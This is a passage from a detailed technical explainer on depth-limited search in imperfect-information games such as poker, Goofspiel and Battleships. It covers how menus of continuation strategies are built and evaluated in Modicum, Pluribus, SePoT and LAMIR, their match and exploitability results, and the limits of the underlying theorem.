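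Neither restriction applies in the real game, where the opponent can play in ways that are not on the menu and the program searches again after the limit instead of following the blueprint.

### Counting continuations in Rock-Paper-Scissors+

In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the searching player has no move after the limit, so only the menu matters. The table shows the solution for each of several menus and how well that solution does against a real opponent, who can make any move.

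| Opponent's menu | Solution for the player | Computed value | Worst real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium mixture | Any strategy | 0 | As low as −2 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper 80%, Scissors 20% | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Rock, Scissors | Rock 60%, Paper 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Paper, Scissors | Rock 40%, Scissors 60% | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | Rock 40%, Paper 40%, Scissors 20% | 0 | 0 |

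No single continuation makes the equilibrium the only best strategy, because against any continuation at least one pure move does as well as any mixture. If the continuation is the equilibrium mixture, all three moves are equally good.

Two continuations are never enough to single out the equilibrium strategy. Each of the player's strategies can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors. The strategies that average at least 0 against a given continuation lie on one side of a straight line. This line passes through the equilibrium point, because the equilibrium strategy averages exactly 0 against everything. The opponent's equilibrium mixture has no such line, since every strategy averages 0 against it. With two lines through the same point, there are always other strategies that average at least 0 against both continuations.

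In most cases the two lines leave a wedge, and strategies inside it average more than 0 against both continuations. The solver then picks one of these instead of the equilibrium, as it does for the three pairs in the table. If the lines coincide and the strategies that beat one continuation lose to the other, every strategy on the shared line is a solution. This happens if one continuation always plays Rock and the other plays Paper two thirds of the time and Scissors one third. The solutions then include the equilibrium, but also always playing Rock, which loses 1 point per round to Paper.

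A strategy averages at least 0 against all three pure continuations only if p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p. Together these mean that p, 2s and r are equal, so the only such strategy is 40–40–20.

The choice of continuations matters as well as their number. A menu of Rock, Scissors and the equilibrium mixture also has three entries, but it allows the player to choose Rock every time. Three continuations force the equilibrium only if the opponent needs all three to make up the 40–40–20 mixture.

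A poker player has far too many pure continuations to list. Brown and colleagues argue that a short list can still cover many strategies, because the opponent chooses from it separately at each information set at the depth limit. With ten continuations and 100 information sets, the opponent has 10^100 combinations. Combining continuations doesn't help if the list lacks the right response at a particular information set, or in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, where the opponent has only one information set.

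### Making a menu by biasing the blueprint

A menu should contain varied but sensible strategies. Brown and colleagues' bias approach starts with the opponent's blueprint, multiplies the probability of one kind of action by 10, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%. Biasing it toward folding gives weights of 200, 50 and 30, which rescale to about 71%, 18% and 11%. Modicum used four continuations at the end of the second betting round: the blueprint itself and versions biased toward folding, toward checking and calling, and toward betting and raising.

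If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, each of these strategies is still a best response to the other player's blueprint strategy. At equilibrium, a player mixes only between actions with the same expected payoff, so changing the proportions doesn't lower that payoff unless the other player adapts.

The approach works perfectly in Rock-Paper-Scissors+. Multiplying Rock by 10 in the equilibrium mixture gives 87% Rock, 9% Paper and 4% Scissors. This is the same as playing pure Rock 78% of the time and the equilibrium mixture otherwise. Because the equilibrium mixture averages 0 against everything, the biased strategy gains from the same mistakes as pure Rock, but 78% as much on average. The versions biased toward Paper and Scissors work the same way, and the three together force the equilibrium.

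Biasing multiplies an action's probability by ten, so it cannot introduce an action that the blueprint never uses. In the earlier example of a player on guard, the opponent's attack succeeds only if the player has dropped the guard. Suppose the player decides secretly whether to stay on guard, and the search stops before the opponent responds. If the opponent never attacks in the blueprint, no biased version attacks either. Staying on guard and dropping it then look equally good, so the search may drop the guard.

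### Making a menu from best responses

The self-generative approach searches for the missing responses, starting with a menu that contains only the opponent's blueprint. The program solves a depth-limited game from the start of play, then computes an approximate best response to a player who uses the resulting strategy before the limit and the blueprint after it. It adds this response to the menu and repeats these steps until the menu is large enough. Each best response is much easier to compute than an equilibrium because the other player's strategy is fixed. The procedure resembles the double oracle algorithm that inspired DORA's search for missing Diplomacy moves, but it adds whole strategies for the rest of the game.

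In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, suppose the menu starts with only the opponent's equilibrium mixture. Every strategy then looks equally good, so the solver might return always Scissors. The best response is Rock, which joins the menu. The solver might next return always Paper, which adds Scissors, and then always Rock, which adds Paper. After that, the equilibrium strategy is the only solution left. In the guard example, the first solution that drops the guard leads the program to add an attack, and the next solution stays on guard.

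Modicum used this approach for the first betting round, with ten continuations.

### Weakening continuations that are too strong

A real blueprint only approximates an equilibrium, so some continuations will exploit it. In the shortened game, the opponent can take advantage of the blueprint's mistakes but the searching player cannot correct them, so the searching player plays too cautiously before the limit.

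In the earlier betting example with the $1,000 pot, suppose the search stops just before the bet and the searching player will be the caller. The position is worth $250 to a caller who plays well. A caller whose blueprint calls every bet also averages $250 against the equilibrium bettor, who bluffs with half the losing hands, but averages $0 against a continuation that never bluffs. If the search lets the bettor choose that continuation, it values the position at $0 and selects another line of play worth $100 instead. This is a mistake, because the program would search again before calling and could work out that it should call only half the time.

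Brown and colleagues fix this by "weakening" such continuations. At each of the opponent's information sets, the program calculates how much more the opponent would earn against the searching player's blueprint by playing the continuation instead of their own blueprint. It subtracts this amount from the continuation's payoff at every position in the information set. In the example, an opponent with a losing hand averages −$500 under the blueprint, because they bluff $1,000 half the time and the caller always calls. Never bluffing earns them $0 with the same hand, so weakening subtracts $500. With a winning hand, the opponent bets and earns the same under both strategies, so nothing is subtracted. The position is again worth $250 to the caller.

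Since the deduction is the same at every position in an information set, a weakened continuation still does better against some of the searching player's hands than against others. The searching player therefore still has a reason not to reach the limit with a predictable set of hands. A simpler method is to deduct a flat amount, such as a small percentage of the pot, from every continuation except the blueprint.

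### Giving the searching player a choice too

Weakening changes the payoffs but leaves the searching player's later strategy fixed. Brown and colleagues mention another option, which is to let both players choose a continuation. In the betting example, suppose the caller may choose between always calling and always folding, and the bettor, who always bets a winning hand, may choose between always bluffing and never bluffing with a losing one. The caller averages:

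| | Bettor always bluffs | Bettor never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Caller always calls | $500 | $0 |
| Caller always folds | $0 | $500 |

The bettor can hold the caller to $0 if the caller uses only one of the two strategies. By choosing each half the time, the caller gets $250 whatever the bettor does, which is the correct value of the position.

Brown and Sandholm adopted this approach in Pluribus, a six-player poker program from 2019. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), they explain that fixing only the searching player's strategy is sound in theory for two-player zero-sum games but makes that player relatively defensive in practice. In Pluribus, every player still in the hand chooses among the blueprint and three biased versions of it, made by multiplying probabilities by 5 instead of 10. They describe the new method as simpler and more effective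 than penalising the opponent. They did not measure the effect of each innovation in Pluribus separately, because the luck in poker would have made this too expensive.

Each position needs four values if one player has four continuations to choose from, and sixteen if both players do, one for every pair of continuations.

### Tables, rollouts and networks

In a small game, a program can calculate the values exactly by going through the whole game tree once, but in a large game it has to estimate them. Modicum stored its estimates for the end of the first betting round in a 240-megabyte table.

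There are far more positions at the end of the second round, so Modicum used rollouts there. A rollout plays the rest of the hand at random according to the two players' strategies and records the result. Modicum kept the continuation strategies in memory and ran three rollouts each time the solver reached the limit. Brown and colleagues found that three worked best given how fast the computer could read its memory. The results vary with the cards that come up, but the solver uses many results, so much of this noise averages out.

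The opponent's actual bets could lead to positions that the blueprint did not contain. Modicum matched each such position to one in the blueprint with a similar sequence of bets and used the blueprint position's value as a fraction of the pot. For example, if the blueprint position was worth a fifth of a $500 pot, a position with $600 in the pot would count as $120. Modicum still relied on a kind of rounding to estimate what would happen after the limit, but it calculated its reply from the exact bet.

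A neural network can replace the rollouts. Brown and colleagues trained one on 180 million examples per player to convert 34 numbers describing a position into four values, one per continuation. Modicum evaluated every position at the limit before solving began, which took 5 to 10 seconds per subgame. It did not have to re-evaluate them as the strategies changed, because each continuation's values stay the same and only the opponent's choice among them changes. Methods that give a position a single value based on the players' current beliefs have to update that value as the beliefs change.

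### Learning the menu

Folding, calling and raising are obvious ways to bias a poker strategy, but other games may lack such natural categories. In 2023, Kubíček, Burch and Lisý presented a method that learns a menu instead. It starts with a neural network trained to play the game and learns several "transformations", each shifting the network's action probabilities by a fixed distance in some direction. Every training update also shifts these probabilities, and the method adjusts the transformation closest to that shift. An update should improve play against the current opponent, so its direction is likely to point toward strategies that matter, although Kubíček and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a good menu.

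A second network learns the value of each transformation from the same training games, so training requires no search. In a five-card version of Goofspiel, searching with these values produced a less exploitable strategy than playing directly from the first network. Stopping the search after each player had made two or three moves worked better than stopping after one. Even a perfect second network would leave some error, because the strategy it evaluates is not an exact equilibrium and the learned continuations may not be best responses to any strategy.

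In their January 2026 experiments, Kubíček and colleagues trained values this way for Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. They let both players choose a continuation at the limit, as Pluribus did.

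## How well did Modicum play, and how many continuation strategies were enough?

Brown and colleagues built Modicum to test whether a small number of continuation strategies would be enough in full-sized poker. With ten continuations at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second, it narrowly beat two champion programs whose strategies had taken hundreds or thousands of times as much computation. They measured how the number of continuations affects exploitability only in a smaller game, and later research suggests that the effect varies a great deal from game to game.

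### Building and running Modicum

Modicum's blueprint took 700 core hours, or about a week on a four-core machine, and 16 gigabytes of memory. Baby Tartanian8's strategy took about 2 million core hours and 18 terabytes, and Slumbot's took about 250,000 core hours and 2 terabytes. Modicum could use a much rougher blueprint because it never played from the blueprint and needed it only to estimate values at the depth limit. After the first round, the blueprint sorted hands into 30,000 groups, whereas Libratus's had 1.25 million in the last round alone.

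Modicum ran on a four-core processor and took an average of 20 seconds per hand. If the opponent made a first-round bet that wasn't in its model, Modicum added the bet, solved the whole round again in 30 seconds and saved the result for reuse. Libratus had needed a night on a supercomputer to add about three such bets. In the second round, each of Modicum's searches took 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the pot size. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand with a variant of CFR that leaves the first half of the iterations out of the average strategy and gives less weight to the earliest regrets. These changes made its subgame solutions about a third as exploitable.

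### One missing bet, one to sixteen values

To measure exploitability exactly, Brown and colleagues used flop hold'em, the version that ends after the second betting round. The program's model contained bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent opened with three quarters of the pot. The program found its reply as follows:

1. It solved the model with 1,000 iterations of CFR, which left less than 1 mbb per hand of exploitability within the model.
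2. It used the self-generative approach to build a menu for the opponent, and stored a value for each continuation at every position at the end of the first round.
3. It built a subgame that started just after the unfamiliar bet and stopped at the end of the first round. Each position at the limit took the average of the values at two matching positions, one reached after a half-pot bet and one after a pot-sized bet.
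4. Once the shared cards appeared, it solved the rest of the game with safe re-solving.

With one value per position, which assumes the opponent will follow the blueprint from then on, the reply was more exploitable than one found by translating the bet into one of the two in the model. With more values, it became much less exploitable than the translated reply. With sixteen, it was nearly as hard to exploit as if the model had contained the bet from the start. A subgame running to the end of the game would have produced a slightly better reply, but it would have been about 10,000 times larger.

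These conditions were easier than those of a real match. The blueprint was almost exact within its model, and the unfamiliar bet lay halfway between two familiar ones, so averaging their values was reasonable. The test also covered only menus made from best responses, like the one in Modicum's first round. Brown and colleagues did not measure how exploitable a player is when using the biased menu from Modicum's second round. Computation time also grows in proportion to the number of values, so sixteen values take about four times as long as four.

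### Narrow wins over two champions

The table gives Modicum's results in mbb per hand, with 95% confidence intervals. Brown and colleagues used AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck from match results.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
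| Search with menus of continuations | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |
| The same, with a neural network replacing the second-round rollouts | −11 ± 10 | not reported |

Both wins are barely statistically significant. The true margin could be as low as 1 mbb per hand against Baby Tartanian8 and 2 against Slumbot, whereas Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63. Brown and colleagues made the test harder by avoiding bets that the opponents' models probably lacked, so Modicum gained little from the opponents' rounding of such bets. Modicum might have won by more if it had been designed to use them, as Li and Huang's program later was against Slumbot.

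Against Baby Tartanian8, most of the improvement came from search itself. The full program did 63 mbb per hand better than its blueprint. Searching with a single value accounted for 47 of that, and the menus of continuation strategies added the other 16. If the matches were independent, the margin of error on those 16 is about 9, so the menus very probably helped. Against Slumbot, the menus added 12 with a margin of about 17, so that gain could be chance.

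The version with the neural network did no better than the search with one value per position, although the network supplied four. Brown and colleagues had kept the network small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, so that it would run quickly on four cores. Using several values apparently helps only when the estimates are fairly accurate.

Match results like these are also a poor guide to exploitability, because they don't add up from one opponent to the next. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten Slumbot by 36 mbb per hand, and Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6. But Modicum beat Slumbot by only 11, far less than the sum of 42. Based on the flop hold'em experiment, Brown and colleagues believed that Modicum was far less exploitable than either opponent.

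### What the reviewers wanted tested

Three anonymous reviewers assessed the paper by Brown and colleagues for NeurIPS 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. One expected performance to depend heavily on which continuations were on the menu, and complained that the paper neither tested this nor explained why Modicum built its menus differently in the first two rounds. The reviewer also asked whether longer menus would keep helping and how much the blueprint's quality mattered, and thought that experiments on modest computers could have answered all of this. The flop hold'em experiment does test menu length, but only for a reply to one bet.

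Another reviewer objected to the comparison with DeepStack, which values positions based on what the players believe about each other's cards. The submitted paper argued that menus work better in poker, partly because DeepStack had never beaten earlier top programs in a published match. The reviewer replied that "lack of an experiment is not evidence," which seems right, since such a match could have gone either way. The reviewer suggested putting DeepStack's kind of evaluation into Modicum's search and comparing the exploitability of the two versions in small games, and also asked for tests in games other than poker. The published version by Brown and colleagues still suggests that DeepStack's approach may not be efficient enough for games like poker.

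### SePoT in Goofspiel and Battleships

Tests outside poker came five years later, using Multi-Agent Search with Policy Transformations (SePoT), which learns its continuation strategies during training. At the depth limit, SePoT uses the same kind of evaluation as Modicum, with ten learned continuations for the opponent. But it starts every search with a Resolving gadget, which Modicum did not use in its first two rounds.

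Kubíček and colleagues added SePoT to Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a self-play training method that had reached human expert level in the board game Stratego. The combined program chose moves with its neural network while the subgame was large, and searched once fewer than a set number of histories (complete sequences of moves and hidden choices) were possible. They played it against separately trained RNaD networks that never searched. Each network trained for three days, and each game had over 100,000 simulated matches. The table shows SePoT's average reward multiplied by 100, with searches limited to subgames of fewer than 100,000 histories.

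| Game | SePoT's result against RNaD |
|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 8 cards, random order of prizes | 3.1 ± 0.2 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, prizes in descending order | 3.5 ± 0.1 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random order of prizes | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| Battleships, 3×3 board | 6.5 ± 0.1 |
| Battleships, 5×5 board | 83.5 ± 0.5 |
| Battleships, 7×7 board | 42.1 ± 0.9 |

If a win counts as 100 and a loss as −100, a result of 83.5 means winning about 92% of games, while 3.5 means winning just under 52%. The gains in Goofspiel are small because most of its subgames were too large to search. In Battleships, each shot reveals information, so the subgames soon become small enough to search.

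The size of the gain also depends on how badly the network plays by itself. Kubíček and colleagues describe a position from the 5×5 game in which only five squares are worth shooting at. After three days of training, the RNaD network chose one of them less than 45% of the time. Almost any reasonable search would do well against a network with such obvious faults, and the matches do not separate the benefit of the menu from that of searching.

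Exploitability is more informative, and Kubíček and colleagues measured it in Leduc hold'em and five-card Goofspiel, averaging over ten training runs. The search was never more exploitable than the network alone, and often less so. SePoT also takes the gadget's alternative payoffs from a network instead of a previous search, which lets it start searching at any point in the game and made its strategies only slightly more exploitable.

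One of these experiments addresses the reviewer's question about the choice of menu. Kubíček and colleagues wrote 22 continuations for Goofspiel by hand, based on sensible habits such as playing more high cards. Searching with this menu gave less exploitable strategies than searching with the learned one. They attribute the improvement to the knowledge of Goofspiel used to write the menu. But the handmade menu was also more than twice as long, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better continuations from the effect of having more of them.

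### Searching in a learned model

SePoT needs the rules of the game to search, and it cannot search very large subgames. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) introduces LAMIR, a program meant to remove both limits. From records of play, its networks learn to predict which moves are legal, what each pair of moves leads to and what the players score. They also learn to sort each player's information sets into a limited number of groups, such as 20 for each public situation. LAMIR then searches this smaller, learned game instead of the real one.

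LAMIR also offers a choice of continuation strategies at the depth limit, but it lets both players choose, as Pluribus did. Pluribus gave each player four options and LAMIR gives each ten, so every position at the limit needs 100 values, one for each pair of choices. In 15-card Goofspiel, a search one move deep may have up to 20² × 15² × 10², or 9 million, end points. The 20² comes from the groups, the 15² from the players' cards, and the 10² from their choices of continuation.

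Kubíček and Lisý matched three trained copies of LAMIR against six RNaD networks trained on the same number of games. They tried grouping information sets by the player's legal moves, which in Goofspiel are the cards still in hand, and by the strategy LAMIR's own RNaD network would use. The table gives LAMIR's win rates.

| Information sets grouped by | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
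| Legal moves | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| The network's strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The margins of error are below half a percentage point, but they seem to reflect only the luck of individual games, not differences between training runs. With 13 cards, both versions did much better than SePoT's 52%, because LAMIR could search at every decision. But the choice of groups changed the win rate by almost 19 points in the largest game, and neither choice was always better. As with SePoT, the opponent was a network that did not search.

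In five-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, another game of secret bids, LAMIR's strategies were less exploitable than RNaD's when LAMIR had enough groups. They were still slightly exploitable even when every information set had its own group, mainly because the learned model predicted scores imperfectly. Kubíček and Lisý also solved the learned game all the way to the end. This sometimes gave a more exploitable strategy than stopping after one move and using the menu, mostly in Oshi-Zumo, because looking further ahead meant relying on more of the model's mistakes where it was poor.

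LAMIR is designed for games without chance events, which rules out ordinary poker. For a separate test in Leduc hold'em, the researchers had to supply the rules for dealing the public card. LAMIR also keeps every legal action, so a game with thousands of possible bets would still be too large for it to search.

### How long does a menu have to be?

Two continuations are also too few in at least one small game besides Rock-Paper-Scissors+. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) studied a search that exploits a known weak opponent while limiting its own risk. In Leduc hold'em, they gave the searching player only two continuations, one that checks and folds and one that bets and calls. The search then could not find an unexploitable strategy at any setting, which they attribute to the small number of continuations. In a 2×2 version of Battleships with a single one-square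 ship, four continuations gave the best possible results. But on a 5×5 board with two ships of two squares each, covering every relevant pure strategy after a one-move search would require about 10^25 continuations.

Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games*, asked how good a menu of a given length can be. They studied games in which each player makes one choice, and proved that finding the best menu is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case. They also proved that for some games, no short menu gives a good approximation.

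Suppose, for example, that a player hides in one of 100 places and an opponent searches one of them, winning a point for finding the player. The player's best strategy is to use every place equally often, which gives the opponent 0.01 points on average. If the opponent's menu contains only 99 of the places, the solution is to always hide in the hundredth, where a real opponent can win every time.

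Continuations that randomise do better. Ten of them could cover all the places if each searched ten at random. But the solver might still return a strategy that uses only ten hiding places, one from each set of ten, since this looks just as good against the menu. A real opponent would then win 0.1 points on average, so the exploitability is 0.09. According to the theorem by Drabent and colleagues, there are games with n moves for the opponent in which no menu of k continuations can rule out an exploitability of

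(n − k)/(nk) × the range of payoffs.

With n = 100, k = 10 and a payoff range of 1, this is also 0.09.

Two obvious ways of choosing continuations can fail as well. A menu of only the moves that the opponent uses at equilibrium may leave out a threat that deters the player from deviating. In one example by Drabent and colleagues, the resulting loss is about half the range of payoffs. Building a menu one move at a time can fail because in some games every possible addition makes the resulting strategy more exploitable. Modicum's first-round menu grew by one best response at a time, so it could have had this problem, although nothing suggests that it did.

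Drabent and colleagues give a condition under which a menu of moves is reliable. Suppose that for every omitted move, some mixture of the moves on the menu does at most ε worse for the opponent, whatever the player does. Then the player's exploitability is at most ε. Checking this condition requires a complete table of payoffs, which is available only in small games. When they compared several practical ways of building menus, including the learned transformations used in SePoT, the results depended heavily on the game.

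A short menu of continuations may work better in poker than in these one-choice games, because the opponent can combine the continuations in many ways. Modicum's results are consistent with this. However, a win of 6 mbb per hand over a program that could not adapt is weak evidence that Modicum's menus contained every response that mattered.

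## What does the depth-limit theorem guarantee?

Brown and colleagues prove a theorem about depth-limited search, Proposition 1, for a complete menu and a player who already knows how to play the rest of the game perfectly. It therefore doesn't limit how much Modicum can lose to an opponent who plays in a way its menus left out.

### The statement and its proof

Let x* be an equilibrium strategy for the searching player. The theorem uses two sets of numbers:

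- v(h, y), for every position h at the depth limit and every pure strategy y of the opponent, is the searching player's average result from h onward if that player follows x* and the opponent follows y.
- w(J), for every information set J through which the opponent can enter the subgame, is what the opponent earns from there with a best response to x*.

If the searching player has followed x* up to the start of the subgame, these numbers are enough to calculate an equilibrium strategy inside it. A search that starts at the beginning of the game does not need w(J), because the opponent has had no earlier chance to deviate.

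The proof for that simpler case is short. Write t for the player's strategy before the limit and b for the strategy after it, so that x* = (t*, b*). The search keeps b* fixed and solves

max over t of min over y of u((t, b*), y).

No strategy can guarantee more than the value of the game, and choosing t* guarantees exactly that value, so the maximum equals it. Any t that reaches this maximum forms an equilibrium strategy when combined with b*.

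For a search that starts partway through the game, the proof adds a gadget at the entrance:

1. Extend the subgame to the end of the game, and let the opponent either enter at J or decline and receive w(J). By the safety theorem for subgames solved to the end, the player's solution is part of an equilibrium strategy.
2. Cut this gadget game off at the depth limit. The opponent now chooses a probability p(y) for each pure strategy y, and each position h pays Σ p(y)·v(h, y). Every strategy is equivalent to a mixture of pure ones, so the opponent keeps every option. The player loses some, because the values assume x* after the limit.
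3. Losing these options costs the player nothing. The player can still follow x* before the limit, and no strategy does better than x* against an opponent who may reply in any way.
4. Any solution of the shortened game therefore does at least as well as x*. Joined to x* everywhere else, it forms an equilibrium strategy.

### What the theorem requires and what Modicum did

| The theorem requires | Modicum's practice |
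|---|---|
| Two players and a zero-sum game | The same |
| The player has followed x* so far | It had followed the results of its own earlier searches |
| The player will follow x* after the limit | It searched again when play got there |
| Exact values, calculated against x* | It estimated values against a rough blueprint for a reduced game |
| A value for every pure strategy of the opponent | It used ten continuations at the end of the first round and four at the end of the second |
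| The opponent's best-response values at the entrance | It used unsafe solving in the first two rounds and for its first search in the third |

Only the first requirement holds. The gap is smallest in the first betting round, where Modicum re-solved the whole round from the start after an unfamiliar bet. Even there, its earlier actions in the hand came from a previous solution, which might belong to a different equilibrium.

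In the second round, each search began just before the opponent's latest bet. Modicum estimated the opponent's likely hands with Bayes' rule, assuming the opponent had played the strategy Modicum had calculated for them, and each search passed its estimates to the next. An opponent who had played differently could therefore exploit Modicum by arriving with hands to which it had assigned low probability. Entry values are meant to prevent this. From the third round on, Modicum solved to the end of the game, so the depth-limit theorem no longer applied. Its first search in this phase was unsafe. It then switched to safe solving, taking the alternative payoffs from the previous subgame.

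A complete menu would be too large to compute. An opponent with three actions at each of 100 later information sets has 3^100 pure strategies, or about 5 × 10^47, and every position at the depth limit would need a value for each of them.

The reviewer who had objected to the comparison with DeepStack also objected to the use of this theorem. The guarantees depend on the player following the blueprint, but Brown and colleagues state that Modicum never does. Its blueprint came from a reduced game and was probably very different from the strategy that Modicum calculated during play. The reviewer could not see how the theory would help unless the blueprint already solved the game, in which case nobody would need to search. After reading Brown and colleagues' reply, the reviewer still saw no way to get "any real bounds" for the program as used.

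This criticism is correct. Proposition 1 identifies a case where the method is exactly right, but it gives no rate at which exploitability grows as a program moves away from it. Schmid also calls the guarantees of Modicum's evaluation method very limited.

### A version for imperfect blueprints

Kovařík and colleagues restate the theorem without assuming that the blueprint is an equilibrium. Let β be any strategy for the searching player. Suppose the values are exact, the player follows β after the limit, and the opponent may choose any pure strategy that is not dominated. Then any solution of the depth-limited game can be extended to a strategy for the whole game that is no more exploitable than β. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against at least one.

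A search from the beginning of the game does at least as well as β in the worst case. One of its options is to play as β does before the limit, which would reproduce β, and it chooses the option with the best worst case.

One example is Coordinated Matching Pennies, a game from *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020). The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin flip then sends the player to situation A or situation B, where the player also chooses heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the player chooses heads with probability p in A and q in B, the opponent can win |p + q − 1| points on average by playing a best response, so the player's equilibrium strategies are all those with p + q = 1.

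Suppose β always chooses heads, which loses 1 point per game to an opponent who also always chooses heads. A search covers situation A, but B is beyond its limit. The opponent has no moves left, so the menu cannot omit anything. With heads fixed in B, the search chooses tails in A, which reduces exploitability from 1 to 0.

Kovařík and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the theorem cannot guarantee that a particular algorithm works. To recover an equilibrium before the depth limit, a program must already have the equilibrium strategy for play after it, and it usually cannot compute either part without the other. The researchers still consider the theorem a useful guide for designing heuristics, and cite the success of programs built on it.

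Their restatement guarantees a result no worse than the blueprint, even when the blueprint is poor. But this would be a weak guarantee for a program like Modicum, even with a complete menu, because its blueprint grouped hands together, and older competition programs that did the same could lose thousands of mbb per hand.

### Can the two errors cancel?

Kovařík and colleagues conjecture that the errors from a rough blueprint and a short menu tend to cancel. This is plausible because fixing the player's later strategy lowers the computed values, while restricting the opponent raises them.

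Some indirect evidence also supports it. In the miniature poker experiments with missing bets, reducing both players' choices gave slightly less exploitable strategies than reducing only the opponent's. Modicum's designers deliberately balanced the two errors when they weakened continuations that exploited the blueprint.

But values that are correct on average do not guarantee a good strategy. When neither player could choose Scissors in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the computed value was exactly right, but the solution, always Paper, was as exploitable as any strategy can be. The errors would have to cancel for each option the player compares to produce a good strategy, and neither simplification ensures this.

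### Do ten choices at 100 information sets give 10^100 strategies?

One reviewer called Brown and colleagues' count of 10^100 combinations misleading, arguing that what matters is which strategies the menu covers. The reviewer wanted the claim removed unless the paper showed how the number of combinations relates to the quality of the solution. The claim remains in the published paper.

A larger version of Rock-Paper-Scissors+ supports the reviewer. Suppose a public card with 100 possible values comes up before each round, so the opponent has 100 information sets at the depth limit. A menu of ten continuations that mix only Rock and Paper in different proportions allows 10^100 combinations, but none of them plays Scissors. If the menu includes pure Rock and pure Paper, the solution for every card is still Paper 80% and Scissors 20%, which loses 1.6 points per round to Scissors. A menu of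 just Rock, Paper and Scissors allows only about 5 × 10^47 combinations but produces the exact equilibrium.

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing separately is still an advantage. The paper compares two methods that gradually add best responses to a collection of strategies. PSRO, the older method, mixes whole strategies, so a player in effect picks one at the start of the game. XDO lets a player switch between the collected strategies at every information set.

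In one example, the first player chooses which of two Rock-Paper-Scissors games to play, and both players then make their moves. The second player has nine pure strategies, one for each pair of moves. PSRO had to add all nine in 122 of 150 trials. Each extra Rock-Paper-Scissors game would triple the number of pure strategies, but XDO would need only three of them (always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors), however many games there were. In general, the number of rounds XDO needs grows at most linearly with the number of information sets, while the best known upper bound on PSRO's rounds grows exponentially.

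Modicum's menus fall between these two methods. The opponent chooses a continuation separately at each information set at the limit, but must then keep to it until the end of the hand. At the end of the second betting round, the opponent has seen five cards, so the next card could be any of the other 47. With four continuations, the opponent has four plans at each information set, each covering all 47 cards. If the opponent could choose again after seeing the next card, there would be 4^47 plans, or about 2 × 10^28. Counting the combinations of choices across information sets at the limit does not account for the opponent's inability to switch continuations later.

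XDO also tests whether its collection is large enough. It computes each player's best response in the full game and stops when neither player can gain more than a chosen amount ε by switching to it. The solution is then an approximate equilibrium of the full game. The procedure that built Modicum's first-round menu also used best responses, but it stopped when the menu reached the planned size, even if another response would still have gained something.

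### What changes when a program searches again

The theorem's guarantee covers playing the new strategy before the depth limit and x* after it. A program that searches again later may not play x*. In the Coordinated Matching Pennies example, the search chose tails in situation A because its solution relied on playing heads in B. Suppose the program reaches B and uses unsafe solving, assuming the opponent chose heads and tails equally often. Both choices then look equally good, so it may choose tails. The complete strategy is now always tails, which loses 1 point per game. Each search solved its own problem correctly, but the solutions belong to different equilibria.

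Safe re-solving avoids this mistake. In the first search, an opponent with tails loses 1 point in B. A gadget game that uses this loss as the alternative payoff has only one solution, which is to choose heads.

Šustr and colleagues develop a general theory of such problems. They call a program ε-sound if, over any number of games, it does at least as well on average against every opponent as it would by following some fixed strategy within ε of equilibrium. They distinguish three ways in which a program's decisions can agree with equilibrium play:

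| Type of consistency | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Each decision matches some near-equilibrium strategy | Nothing in general when information is hidden |
| Global | All decisions so far match a single near-equilibrium strategy | Good average results after enough games |
| Strong global | All decisions follow one near-equilibrium strategy fixed in advance | ε-soundness from the first game |

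An opponent can still exploit a globally consistent program. For example, the program PlayCache chooses heads in whichever of two situations, A and B, it meets first and tails in the other, then remembers both choices. Whether a researcher queries A or B first, the answers form an equilibrium strategy. But an opponent who chooses heads in the first game always wins, because PlayCache's first choice is always heads.

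The loss shrinks over repeated play. A globally consistent program's average result over k games falls below the value of the game by at most

ε + nΔ/k,

where n is the number of the player's information sets and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, n and Δ are both 2, so after 1,000 games the second term is 0.004. In no-limit hold'em, with more than 10^160 information sets, no realistic number of hands would make it small.

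Modicum saved its first-round replies to unfamiliar bets, so its strategy, like PlayCache's, could depend on what opponents had done in earlier hands. Measuring a fixed copy of that strategy would therefore not fully describe the program.

A locally consistent method can still be highly exploitable. Online outcome sampling, a 2015 method, samples the whole game but concentrates on the current situation. Its designers stated that it was guaranteed to approach an equilibrium with enough search time. Šustr and colleagues ran the underlying algorithm on Coordinated Matching Pennies, once concentrating on A and once on B. Each run produced a complete strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001. Combining one run's choice in A with the other's choice in B, as the method does in play, gave an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million iterations. Šustr and colleagues had set the starting conditions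 to make the runs likely to reach different equilibria, so the result shows that the problem exists, but not how large it usually is.

Šustr and colleagues state that programs that use safe re-solving throughout are strongly globally consistent, and give DeepStack and Libratus as the standard examples. This describes an idealised version of Libratus, since the real program used unsafe solving when a hand first reached the third round. Modicum relied on unsafe solving much more, so the result does not cover it either.

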